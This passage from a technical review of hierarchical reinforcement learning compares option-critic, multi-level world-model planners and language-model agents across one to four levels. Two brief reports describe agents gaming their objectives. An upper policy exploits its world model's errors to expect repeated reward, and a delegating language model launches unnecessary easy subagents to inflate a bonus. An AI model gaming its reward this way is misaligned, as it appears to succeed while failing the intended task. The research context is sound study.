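The highest stopping rule therefore gets a learning signal 25 times weaker than the lowest one, other things being equal. Longer options at the bottom weaken the signal further. If the lower options stop at every step, the signal reaches the top at full strength, but those options no longer provide temporal abstraction. This weakening affects only the stopping rules. In Riemer and colleagues' algorithm for small problems, the policies at all levels update after every primitive action, though they still face non-stationarity because they learn together.

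### One to four levels compared

Riemer and colleagues first tested agents in a four-room grid where the start and goal changed every episode, running each agent 50 times. Agents with three levels learned faster than those with two, which learned faster than those with one. Adding a fourth level brought diminishing returns.

In a small puzzle with six states in a row, the agent earned the full reward only if it visited the far end before returning. Agents with two and three levels both found good solutions, but those with three seemed to find them faster. However, the best settings for this puzzle gave deeper agents a higher *temperature*, which made their choices more random. The temperature was 0.01 for one level, 0.1 for two and 1 for three. The deeper agents may therefore have learned faster partly because they explored more.

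The seven-storey building was harder. Agents started in the basement and had to find a goal on the top floor, but could observe only the cells around them. They earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for hitting a wall. The flat and two-level agents scored near zero, which an agent can do just by avoiding walls. The three-level agent reached the goal fairly often, though its results varied a lot.

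In the largest test, a single agent learned 21 Atari games at once: seven with mazes, seven shooting games with most of the action in view, and seven with a more limited view. Each agent trained for 10 million frames per game and then played another 3 million without learning. Riemer and colleagues clipped the rewards, which limits how much any single reward counts, and averaged the results over five runs.

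| Levels | Clipped reward per episode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.43 ± 2.29 |
| 2 | 10.56 ± 0.49 |
| 3 | 13.12 ± 1.46 |

The third level raised the average by 24%, about as much as the second did. The agents played the same games in training and evaluation, so the result doesn't measure performance on new games. Riemer and colleagues report that all the agents struggled.

The two-level agent had at least as many options as the three-level agent had combinations of options, so a larger supply of skills can't explain the third level's advantage. This makes the comparison fairer than many in the field. On Atari, the two-level agent had 16 options, while the three-level agent had three high-level options with three choices below each, or nine combinations. In the four-room grid, the two-level agent did best with four options, and the three-level agent had two at each layer, which also gives four combinations.

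### What the Atari options did

Riemer and colleagues also measured how long options lasted in the agents with median performance. In the three-level agent, high-level options lasted between 3.2 and 9.7 steps on average, depending on the game. They lasted longer than the two-level agent's options in 15 of the 21 games.

The low-level options were much shorter. In 13 games they lasted less than two steps on average, so they did little more than pick single actions. Even these figures may be too high, because the count ignores stops after which the agent immediately picked the same option again. In *Ms. Pacman*, the low-level options lasted 7.5 steps, but the high-level ones lasted only 7.6, so the two layers worked on almost the same timescale. The third level was meant to create two clearly different timescales above the primitive actions, but few games had them.

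The agent also barely used part of its hierarchy. Under one of the high-level options, it used one low-level option almost all the time, another for 4% of total playing time, and the third hardly ever. It used the second option mostly in one game, *Bank Heist*. The two-level agent also used its options unevenly, spending about 81% of its time on five of the 16.

One encouraging result from Riemer and colleagues is that the three-level agent shared its options more widely between games than the two-level agent did. Among each agent's seven most-used options, a single game accounted for 41% of an option's use on average with two levels, but only 15% with three. This may mean that the three-level agent learned more general skills, although options that all behave alike could produce the same pattern.

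### Why learned options shrink

Bacon and colleagues had already found that options tended to become shorter during training. They expected this because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. The task reward gives the agent no reason to prefer long options.

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) traces the problem to the stopping rule's update. Suppose the upper policy aims for the best option, and options A and B are worth 10 and 9 in some state. Choosing again is worth 10, so continuing A has an advantage of 0 and continuing B has one of −1. The update therefore makes B more likely to stop and leaves A unchanged. Because no option can be worth more than the best one, the update never makes an option less likely to stop.

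Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to every advantage, which makes option A slightly more likely to continue. In some experiments they also penalised the agent for switching options. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) developed this penalty into the *deliberation cost*, which is subtracted from the reward at each switch. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the cost as the margin by which a new option has to beat the current one. Switching may be useful in some places and wasteful in others, so *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one learned separately for each state and option.

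*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) instead drops the learned stopping rule. The upper policy decides in advance how long an option will run, from 1 to 128 steps, and each option learns from its own reward. It builds on *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), which contrasts its method with those that learn from the task reward alone. These remedies all apply to agents with two levels.

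Cannon and Şimşek (2024) write in *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies* that options can also collapse because they all converge to the same behaviour or because the agent keeps choosing one of them. They consider both option-critic and its deeper version prone to this.

Liu and Jing also question whether option-critic's success came from long options. On the four-room grid, they compared the usual agent with one whose options had to stop after every step. They also trained a third agent whose options had to stop after every step and took random actions 10% of the time during training. They turned off this extra randomness for all tests and averaged the results over 350 runs.

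| Number of options | Learned stopping: steps to goal | Forced stopping: steps to goal | Forced stopping, trained with more exploration: steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 963 | 963 | 37 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 | 45 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 | 55 |
| 8 | 117 | 123 | 85 |

Adding options helped just as much when they lasted only one step. They helped because the options' policies barely explored. In each state, an option settled on the first action that looked good and then stopped learning there. On one version of the grid, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But the chance that all the options were wrong in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, so at least one was usually right. With more exploration, a single option solved the task and extra ones made the agent perform worse.

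Liu and Jing did not test three levels. On the four-room grid, Riemer and colleagues ran their hierarchical agents at a temperature a thousand times higher than option-critic's original setting, so the options probably explored more. A similar test for three levels would force the low-level options to stop at every step to see whether the advantage over two levels remains. Riemer and colleagues did not run this test, and in most of the Atari games their low-level options already stopped at almost every step. The third level may therefore have helped for some reason other than adding a new timescale.

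### Finding options in recorded behaviour

Fox, Stoica and colleagues had already built options from other options in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017), but they learned them from recordings of states and actions, not from reward. Their method assumes that a hidden set of options produced the recordings, and searches for the options that make the recorded actions most likely.

The search alternates between two steps. It first estimates which option was probably running at each moment and where it stopped. It then adjusts each option's policy to fit the actions in its stretches of the recording, and each stopping rule to fit where those stretches end. If a recording shows an agent walking east through a door and then north along a corridor, the method may use one option for each part.

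To add a level, the method treats the finished options as extra actions and searches the same recordings again. Higher levels could complicate the search because the number of possible combinations of options grows exponentially with depth. Fox and colleagues avoid this by assuming, while they look for one layer of options, that the levels above it choose at random. In their experiments, this assumption did little harm and sometimes helped.

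The discovery step works by imitation. An option scores well if it reproduces part of a recording, whether or not that part earned any reward, and the method can't find skills that the recordings don't contain. Riemer and colleagues therefore describe it as applicable only to imitation learning. But Fox and colleagues gave the discovered options to a reinforcement learning agent, and the recordings didn't have to come from an expert. In one experiment, a flat agent trained for 2,000 episodes and supplied the recordings. It then started again with the options discovered from them, and learned faster. The flat agent has to make some progress first, because recordings of random behaviour contain no useful skills.

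On a four-room grid with 50 expert recordings, the first layer of options moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms or from one side to the other. The second layer combined these into options for reaching a particular room. An agent with both layers, which has three levels, learned faster than one with only the first layer, but it also had eight options instead of four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Fox and colleagues' Atari agents had a single layer of options, which sped up learning in four of five games.

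### Options of options in recent work

Klissarov and colleagues list hierarchical option-critic among several extensions of option-critic. Most recent systems that build options from other options no longer learn every level at once from the task reward.

*Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) returns to an arrangement much like Dayan and Hinton's maze. The designers divide a grid into blocks of increasing size. Each option moves the agent into a neighbouring block by calling options for smaller blocks, and it earns its own reward for crossing the right border. The layers train one at a time from the bottom up, each freezing before the next begins. On 16-by-16 grids with holes to avoid, the agent reached a high success rate sooner than flat Q-learning but took longer to level off. If the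 lowest layer hadn't fully learned to avoid holes, the layers above inherited its mistakes. Slightly wrong learning rates or training times often made the whole agent fail.

Cannon and Şimşek build their options from patterns that recur in successful solutions to earlier tasks. They turn the most useful patterns into fixed options, let the agent solve tasks with them, then look for patterns that include the new options. The agent uses reinforcement learning to choose among its options, but the stopping rules need no training because an option normally ends when its sequence of actions is complete.

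*Option-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing programs with unfamiliar software libraries. Its lowest options are single function calls, its middle options are short sequences of calls, such as loading data, transforming it and collecting the result, and its highest options are whole programs. For one library, it has 156 options at the lowest level and 73 in the middle. The system finds the middle options by analysing which functions can pass data to each other, so the library's structure determines these skills before the system receives any reward.

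## Planning with world models at several timescales

Most of the agents described so far learn policies, which make a choice directly from the current situation. A level can also be a planner, which uses a world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead and picks the best sequence before the agent moves. The goal is needed only during planning, so the same trained model can be used for many goals.

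Recent systems often plan from camera images. An *encoder* network turns each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the world model predicts how actions change those numbers. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for actions that the world model predicts will lead to a latent state close to the goal's. The agent carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again.

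### What a second planner adds

A single planner of this kind works well when the goal is near. Over longer tasks, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Distance to the goal can also be a poor measure of progress. To move a cup across a table, a robot arm must first reach for the cup, which may take the arm farther from its position in the goal image.

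HWM, the two-level planner described earlier from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, supplies nearer subgoals. When a real robot arm had to pick up a cup or a box and place it elsewhere, a flat planner failed all 50 trials with each object. HWM succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. Given an extra image of the arm at the grasping point, the flat planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. Its world model was therefore good enough for the task, but the planner had lacked an intermediate goal.

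HWM's advantage over the flat planner grew with distance to the goal in Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. With goals 25 time steps away, HWM succeeded 89% of the time and the flat planner 84%. With goals 75 steps away, HWM succeeded 61% of the time and the flat planner 17%. A flat model with slightly more parameters than HWM succeeded 15% of the time at that distance, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

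Director (Hafner et al., 2022) combines two levels of policy with a world model learned from images. As Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) explain in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, a manager policy sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, and a worker policy earns reward for bringing the latent state closer to it. Both policies train on sequences generated by the world model. The manager can set subgoals that the worker can't reach, so Sharma and colleagues trained a manager to choose among five kinds of subgoal. Four lie at fixed distances, each twice as far away as the last, and the fifth has no fixed distance. This worked better than using one fixed distance. The agent still has only two levels, because a single manager chooses among the timescales.

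### How H-JEPA learns and plans

H-JEPA, the system by Zhang and colleagues, uses a stack of up to four planners. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts future latent states instead of future images. The system learns from recorded images and actions without any reward, so its results are evidence more about learned abstraction and planning than about learning from reward.

In the simulated tasks, level 1 encodes an image and predicts the latent state five environment steps later, given the actions in between. Level 2 takes every second latent state from level 1 and passes it through another encoder. It also compresses the actions between those states into a *macro-action* of four numbers, and predicts ten environment steps ahead. Levels 3 and 4 work the same way, but predict 20 and 40 steps ahead.

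Each level has its own prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{\tau=1}^{c}\left\| F^{(\ell)}\!\left(z^{(\ell)}_{\leq\tau},\, a^{(\ell)}_{\leq\tau}\right) - z^{(\ell)}_{\tau+1}\right\|^2$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}$ and $a^{(\ell)}$ are the latent states and actions at level $\ell$, $F^{(\ell)}$ is the predictor, and $c$ is the number of predictions per training clip, which is three in these tasks. An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image to the same latent state. A second term prevents this by pushing the latent states towards a normal distribution.

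Training adjusts both the encoders and the predictors to minimise the sum of these losses over all levels. A level can therefore reduce its loss either by predicting better or by leaving what it can't predict out of its representation.

Training on recordings avoids much of the non-stationarity, as it does in HIQL, but the descriptions still change during training because each level builds on the encoder below it.

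Planning runs from the top down. The top level, $L$, encodes the goal image as $g^{(L)}$ and searches for $H$ macro-actions that bring its last predicted state as close as possible to the goal:

$$\min_{a^{(L)}}\left\| \hat{z}^{(L)}_{H} - g^{(L)}\right\|^2$$

The first state in this plan, $\hat{z}^{(L),*}_1$, becomes the subgoal for the level below. The lower level describes the world differently, so it passes its own prediction through the upper encoder, $E^{(\ell+1)}$, before comparing the two:

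$$\min_{a^{(\ell)}}\left\| E^{(\ell+1)}\!\left(\hat{z}^{(\ell)}_{2}\right) - \hat{z}^{(\ell+1),*}_{1}\right\|^2$$

The subscript is 2 because two lower steps cover one upper step. Finally, level 1 produces primitive actions. The agent carries out ten of them, and then all the levels plan again from a new image.

In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and each primitive action consists of eight torques. The flat planner initially looks 23 steps ahead, with five actions per step, so it must choose 920 numbers at once. In the three-level version, the top planner looks five steps ahead and chooses 20 numbers, the middle planner chooses 8, and the bottom planner chooses 80. Both versions look about 100 primitive actions ahead.

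### Results with one to four levels

Zhang and colleagues tested each depth on 50 tasks per environment, with three training runs. Besides AntMaze and Push-T, they used FourRoom, where an agent moves between rooms while an irrelevant dot moves around, and Cube, where a robot arm must grasp and lift a cube. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

| Levels | AntMaze | FourRoom | Cube | Push-T |
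|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 ± 3.5% | 40.7 ± 6.8% | 32.0 ± 6.1% | 40.0 ± 2.3% |
| 2 | 39.3 ± 3.7% | 81.3 ± 6.7% | 47.3 ± 2.7% | 45.3 ± 1.3% |
| 3 | 73.3 ± 3.5% | 96.0 ± 1.1% | 60.0 ± 5.0% | 17.3 ± 3.5% |
| 4 | 63.3 ± 7.7% | 80.0 ± 4.0% | 55.3 ± 4.4% | 0.7 ± 0.7% |

In three of the four environments, each added level up to the third increased success and reduced computation at planning time. The two-level and three-level planners were trained on the same data, and on AntMaze the third level increased success more than the second did. People chose the number of levels and the length of their steps, but the system learned all the descriptions, macro-actions and predictors.

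The fourth level didn't help anywhere, possibly because the tasks are too short for it. The AntMaze routes take 82 environment steps on average, and a level-4 step covers 40, so the top planner has only about two steps to plan. The four-level models also received fewer training updates than the others, because deeper models need longer clips and each pass through the recordings supplies fewer of them.

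The tasks are also short, so a longer horizon probably doesn't explain the third level's large gain on AntMaze. A route of 82 environment steps is only about 16 steps at level 1. By the even-division calculation, a third level would cut the longest horizon only from four decisions to two or three.

### Longer steps or better descriptions?

To compare separate and shared descriptions, Zhang and colleagues built versions of HWM with up to four levels and the same timescales as H-JEPA. HWM did better on average than the flat planner in all four environments, so longer steps helped even without new descriptions. With three levels, separate descriptions nearly doubled the success rate on AntMaze, which implies a rate of roughly 40% for HWM. They also helped on Cube, but less.

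A second test changed only the space in which the planner measures distance to the goal. Zhang and colleagues took the level-1 model from a trained hierarchy and planned with it alone. In some runs, they first passed the predicted outcome and the goal through the upper encoders. No upper planner set any subgoals. The results for the three-level models were:

| Environment | Level 1 alone, own distance | Level 1 alone, best upper-level distance | Full hierarchy |
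|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Under 22.0% | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| FourRoom | 43.3% | 71.3% | 96.0% |
| Cube | 24.7% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Push-T | 30.7% | 28.0% | 17.3% |

On FourRoom, the better measure of distance accounts for about half of the difference between planning with level 1 alone and using the full hierarchy. On AntMaze, it accounts for little by itself. It gives 22%, longer steps in a shared description give roughly 40%, and the two together give 73%, so the planner seems to need both.

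The AntMaze result makes sense because the level-1 description includes the angles of the ant's legs, so an ant in the right place with its legs in a different position can look far from the goal. In the model that Zhang and colleagues mapped, level-1 distances were almost constant except close to the goal, which gives a planner little information about which way to move. At the upper levels, distances rose smoothly along the corridors.

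Subgoals provide a different benefit, which is a distance that falls more steadily as the agent progresses. Even on an expert's route, the distance to the final goal often stalls or rises. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently distance fell, with 1 meaning that it always fell. On AntMaze, the level-1 distance to the final goal scored 0.48, while the distance to the next level-2 subgoal scored 0.94. HWM's subgoals scored equally well, which may explain why it beats a flat planner even though HWM has no new descriptions.

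*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) also gives the upper level of a two-level planner its own description and converts the lower level's predictions into it for comparison. Like H-JEPA, it responds to a limitation of HWM. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* acknowledges that HWM might benefit from coarser upper-level descriptions over longer horizons.

### When upper levels drop detail

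H-JEPA's upper levels discard detail only in some environments. To find out when, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover facts about the scene, such as the ant's position, from each level's latent states. They also measured how quickly each part of the scene changed in the recordings.

In one typical AntMaze recording, the joints and posture changed about eight times as fast as the ant's position, which may explain why the upper levels kept only the position accurately. In FourRoom, the irrelevant dot moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. A prediction further ahead is more likely to include a jump, so the dot's position is harder to predict at the upper levels, and they largely discard it.

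Among six datasets, this happened in those where the fastest part of the scene changed at least three times as quickly as the slowest. In Push-T, Cube and DROID (a collection of real-robot recordings), the ratio was at most 1.6, and the second level kept nearly everything. This is a correlation across a few environments, and speed isn't quite the same as unpredictability, since a leg that swings quickly but regularly could still be easy to predict.

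The third level improved results on Cube even though the upper levels discarded little detail there, so depth can also help in ways other than dropping detail.

The easiest features to predict may also be the wrong ones to keep. The scene, lighting and objects in DROID vary between recordings but change little within each one. A model can therefore predict well by encoding the background and leaving out the robot, as H-JEPA did under its standard training. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer which action connects two successive latent states, which it can't do without information about the robot.

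On DROID, they tested only two levels and never ran the plans on a robot. They compared the planned path of the robot's hand with the recorded path in 16 pick-and-place clips. H-JEPA's plans followed the recorded paths more closely than HWM's or a flat planner's. But this measure predicts success only weakly. When Zhang and colleagues checked it on Cube, every successful attempt scored above a threshold, but so did many failures.

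### Data for the upper levels

Push-T was the one environment where the third level made things worse. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of training data. A training clip has to fit inside one recorded episode, and clips get longer as levels are added:

| Levels | Shortest usable clip | Push-T clips per training pass | Share of the flat model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 steps | 1,981,721 | 100% |
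| 2 | 31 steps | 1,701,446 | 86% |
| 3 | 61 steps | 1,143,623 | 58% |
| 4 | 121 steps | 285,931 | 14% |

Push-T episodes average about 125 steps, so a four-level clip spans nearly a whole episode. The three- and four-level models therefore trained on only 58% and 14% as many transitions per pass as the flat model. HWM also did badly on Push-T at these depths, which suggests that the separate descriptions did not cause the poor results.

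The two deeper models failed in different ways. In the four-level model, even level 1 succeeded only 1.3% of the time when it planned alone. In the three-level model, level 1 succeeded 30.7% of the time alone, but adding the upper planners reduced this to 17.3%. Bad subgoals from the upper levels therefore seem to have caused much of that model's failure.

The number of clips may not fully explain the result. The four-level Cube model had 754,600 clips per pass, fewer than the three-level Push-T model, and still succeeded 55.3% of the time. Short episodes might also limit the variety of long movements in the recordings. Training on longer Push-T episodes would test this more directly.

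The kind of training data also matters. Half of the AntMaze data show the ant wandering in random directions, and the other half show it taking the shortest path to a nearby target. Zhang and colleagues tried different combinations of these in two-level models, training level 1 first and then freezing it. The success rate was 67% with wandering data for level 1 and shortest-path data for level 2, but 2% with the reverse. When both levels had only wandering data, the second level didn't help at all.

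The lower level probably needs to learn the effects of many different movements, while the upper level needs examples of movements that make progress. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the 73.3% for three levels, because the standard two-level model scored 54% in this experiment and 39.3% in the depth comparison. Still, better-chosen data improved the two-level planner considerably, and it might improve a three-level planner too.

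### Diffusion planners with more than two layers

A planner can also use a diffusion model to generate a whole trajectory at once. Hierarchical Diffuser, a two-level system, first generates subgoals at regular intervals and then fills in the actions between them.

SIHD, the system in *Structural Information-based Hierarchical Diffusion for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses three levels for simulated walking and running and four for mazes. It groups recorded states into the nested communities described earlier and cuts each recording wherever the agent moves from one community to another. The last state of each piece becomes a subgoal. In an illustrative 1,000-step recording, the pieces at successive levels are roughly 100, 30 and 8 steps long.

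SIHD's top diffusion model generates widely spaced subgoals that should lead to a high total reward, so SIHD, unlike H-JEPA, needs recordings that include rewards. Each model below fills in the route to the next subgoal, and the lowest one generates states and actions.

SIHD scored higher than Hierarchical Diffuser on every maze dataset. SIHD's extra models add parameters, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models whose combined size matched Hierarchical Diffuser's. The table gives average scores and standard deviations for mazes of increasing size.

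| Maze | Hierarchical Diffuser, two levels | SIHD, same total size | SIHD, full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 128.4 ± 3.6 | 140.7 ± 2.1 | 144.6 ± 2.9 |
| Medium | 135.6 ± 3.0 | 142.5 ± 2.9 | 148.5 ± 2.6 |
| Large | 155.8 ± 2.5 | 157.3 ± 2.0 | 161.7 ± 3.4 |

At equal size, SIHD was clearly better in the two smaller mazes, but its lead in the largest was within the variation between runs. If depth were the main cause, the lead should probably grow with the length of the route, but here it shrank. In separate tasks where a simulated ant walks through mazes, the full-size system's lead did grow with the size of the maze.

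This test rules out model size as the main explanation for the gains in the smaller mazes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. SIHD also differs from Hierarchical Diffuser in where it cuts the recordings, how it guides the lower models, and how it encourages them to visit rarely recorded states. Replacing its hierarchy with two levels on a fixed timescale hurt performance more than removing either the guidance or the encouragement, but this changed both the number of levels and where the recordings were cut.

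Another variant of SIHD cut the recordings at fixed intervals. In mazes where the target changes every episode, it kept only about 40% of the full system's lead over Hierarchical Diffuser. Most of the lead therefore came from choosing better places to cut. The researchers also found that adding too many levels can hurt performance, because each level then has only a short sequence of subgoals to model.

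### When an upper level exploits its model

The results are weaker for a system that learned from reward while gathering its own experience. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) gave each level its own world model and policies. The upper policy chooses an *abstract action*, a compressed code for a stretch of primitive actions. The upper model predicts the state that would follow, and this state becomes the lower policy's goal. As in H-JEPA, the upper model learns from recorded stretches of behaviour, so its training data don't depend on how well the lower policy reaches its goals.

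With two levels, the system matched a flat agent with the same kind of world model in two simple navigation tasks, though it learned more slowly at first. It was slightly worse at reaching with a robot arm and clearly worse at making a two-legged simulated cheetah run. The cheetah often learned to move each leg but not to coordinate them, perhaps because the upper level reacts too slowly for a task that depends on timing.

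Schiewer and colleagues traced part of the problem to *model exploitation*, in which a policy learns to take advantage of its world model's mistakes. They studied a navigation task where reaching the target region earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent went straight to the region but then hovered at its edge. The upper model wrongly predicted that the agent could collect the reward several times without ending the episode.

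The upper model had been reasonably accurate on real recordings, but according to the researchers, the upper policy found states and abstract actions that the recordings didn't cover, where the model's predictions were wrong. A flat agent can correct such a mistake by trying the action and learning from the result. This is harder with abstract actions, because the system doesn't directly control which codes its experience will produce. Limiting the upper policy to a fixed list of abstract actions would guarantee that each had been tried, but performance was poor, probably because the list was too crude.

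HWM and H-JEPA have a partial safeguard against this. Their planners store about 4,000 macro-actions from training and keep each number in a new macro-action within the range of the middle 96% of stored values. These limits still allow unusual combinations of ordinary values. Both systems plan towards a goal image, so their planners have no predicted reward to exploit, but they could exploit errors in the predicted states.

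The systems differ in too many other ways to show how much this safeguard matters. Each extra level adds another set of learned actions and another model that could be wrong about them. Schiewer and colleagues designed their method for any number of levels but tested it with only two, so their experiments don't show whether exploitation gets worse with a third.

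## Hierarchies in language-model agents

In most of the systems described so far, either people supplied the upper levels' subgoals and skills or the agent found them through experience. A *language model* starts with much of this knowledge. It is a network trained to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. That text often explains how to break tasks into steps, so the model can usually list the steps for making a pickaxe before trying any of them. An upper level built from such a model can propose sensible subgoals from the first episode.

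Levels in these agents have three sources. Programmers can write a level into the system, for example by prompting one model to list subgoals and passing each subgoal to another model. Reinforcement learning can train a model to choose subgoals or assign work. A level may also form inside a network trained only to predict what comes next, and researchers then have to look for it. Many systems combine these sources, so good results from a hierarchy that contains a language model don't show that the agent learned the hierarchy.

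### Turning mastered goals into skills

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) trains both levels of a two-level agent with reinforcement learning. The upper level is Mistral 7B, a language model that reads a text description of the scene. The lower level is a much smaller network that receives an image and picks primitive actions. The agent plays a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals that build on one another. For example, a wooden pickaxe requires a table, and a table requires wood.

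At first, the upper policy mostly has to call primitive actions one by one. When a series of calls achieves a goal such as "place table", the method joins all the primitive actions into one sequence, labels it with that goal and trains the lower policy on it. Carta and colleagues call this *compiling* the skill. Once the lower policy has mastered "place table", the upper policy can call it as a single decision when working toward a pickaxe, which makes harder goals achievable.

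The upper policy chooses from a set of goals that changes with the lower policy's abilities. A separate estimator predicts how likely the lower policy is to reach each goal from the current scene, and each goal is included in the set with roughly that probability. This reduces non-stationarity, because the upper policy rarely gets a goal that the lower policy can't yet reach.

The skills grow longer, but every compiled skill picks primitive actions directly, so the agent never gains a third level. In Evans and Şimşek's grid worlds, agents learned more slowly with skills flattened this way than with nested ones. Carta and colleagues' comparisons don't include a nested version.

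After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored 39.1 on a measure that combines success rates on all 17 goals and gives extra weight to hard ones. BOSS, which uses a frozen language model to chain skills first learned from demonstrations, scored 27.6. A flat agent, in which the language model chose every primitive action, scored 23.6. FuN, a two-level agent whose subgoals are points in a learned space, scored 7.8.

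Carta and colleagues then tested the agents on new goals without further training. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Goal | HERAKLES | Flat language model | BOSS | FuN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (trained) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Collect 4 woods (new) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Make wood pickaxe (trained) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Make wood sword (new) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

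The flat agent was the best at making pickaxes but never made a sword, although a sword needs the same preparation and a different last action. HERAKLES could reuse its skills for both. But its results on these two goals varied widely between runs, so its lead over BOSS on them is uncertain. The upper policy's prompt also lists what each primitive action requires, including the wood and table needed for a sword, so the agent didn't have to discover this. Rewording the goals with synonyms lowered HERAKLES's overall score by 16% and BOSS's by 10%.

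### Three levels that mostly give feedback

*ReCAPA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for household and Minecraft tasks that has action, subgoal and trajectory levels. During training, an encoder at each level represents a stretch of behaviour as a vector. The action level learns to predict the subgoal level's vector, and the subgoal level learns to predict the trajectory level's. The prediction errors help train the network that picks actions, so that single steps fit the wider task.

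When the agent runs, a prompted GPT-4o-mini writes the list of subgoals, and the action network proposes several actions. The action level rejects actions that fit the current subgoal poorly, the subgoal level detects when to move on to the next subgoal, and the trajectory level picks the action that best fits the original instruction. None of these three levels sets goals for another. By this report's count, the agent has two decision-makers, GPT-4o-mini and the action network. The three levels supply training signals and scores.

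Zeng and colleagues measured what each level contributes by removing it. They report two sets of results on Behavior and VirtualHome, two benchmarks of simulated household tasks:

| Version | Behavior, appendix | Behavior, main text | VirtualHome, appendix | VirtualHome, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels | 72.2 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| No subgoal level | 62.8 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 70.9 |
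| No trajectory level | 65.4 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 61.4 |

In the appendix, removing the middle level lowered performance by 9.4 points on Behavior and 9.0 on VirtualHome, more than removing the trajectory level did. In the main text, what appears to be the same change lowered performance by 7.1 points on Behavior but raised it by 0.4 on VirtualHome, and removing the trajectory level did more harm on both. The middle level's contribution is therefore uncertain. Even a reliable drop would show only that feedback about subgoals improves the choice of actions, not that a third decision-maker helps.

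### A level found inside a network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for a hierarchy in networks that had not been designed to have one. They trained the networks to predict the next action in recordings of an agent on a grid or a simulated ant visiting coloured locations in a given order. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels. Even so, a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the grid network's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers.

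The researchers then froze this network and added a second one, the *metacontroller*, to steer it. At each step $t$, the metacontroller proposes a code $\tilde{z}_t$, and a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the proposal to adopt:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

A gate value near 0 keeps the old code, and a value near 1 replaces it with the new one. The metacontroller converts $z_t$ into a matrix that changes the activations halfway through the frozen network, and so changes its actions.

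The metacontroller first learned from recordings by helping the frozen network predict the recorded actions. It had access to each whole recording, but a penalty limited how much information its codes could carry. The gate learned to open almost only when the recorded agent moved on to a new subgoal. Each code then worked much like an option, such as "go to blue", with the gate as its stopping rule.

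For reinforcement learning, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that looked ahead with a policy that had access only to the past, and trained this policy to choose codes while keeping everything else fixed. The new tasks had longer sequences of subgoals in new orders, and the agent received a single reward for completing the whole sequence.

The policy reached a high success rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the network's actions had still failed after a million episodes, because random sampling had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task. A version whose gate opened at every step succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve. Codes that lasted for many steps therefore seem to have helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

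Freezing the first network was essential, because when both networks were trained together, the gate usually opened once at the start of a recording and then stayed shut. Option-critic had the opposite problem, with options that tended to shrink to single steps.

The finished agent has two levels, the policy that chooses codes and the steered network that chooses actions. The tasks had only one layer of subgoals, so the experiment couldn't reveal a third level. The networks were also small and learned from recorded behaviour instead of text. Kobayashi and colleagues leave language models to future work.

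### Training agents to delegate

Language-model agents can also form deep chains by launching copies of themselves. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. The agent works by writing short programs, which can call a function that starts a *subagent* with a task and an empty context (the context is the text a model can take into account at once). The subagent can start its own subagents. Each parent receives only its subagent's result, much as Dayan and Hinton's managers had no access to the steps taken below them.

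The same model fills every position in the chain, and reinforcement learning trains it in all of them. An agent with $n$ subagents receives the reward

$$R = s + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s$ measures success on its own task, $s_i$ measures the success of subagent $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. In a test that rewarded the number of successful subagents instead of their success rate, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks. The researchers needed the bonus in only one of their three main benchmarks and otherwise set $\lambda$ to zero.

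One benchmark was a crafting game in which ingredients may need to be crafted first. The agents trained on recipes four to six stages deep. On recipes seven to nine stages deep, the delegating agent succeeded 88% of the time and a flat agent 20%. Giving the flat agent 25 attempts per task raised its success rate to only 48%. On questions that require a chain of web searches, the delegating agent answered 40% correctly and the flat agent 24%.

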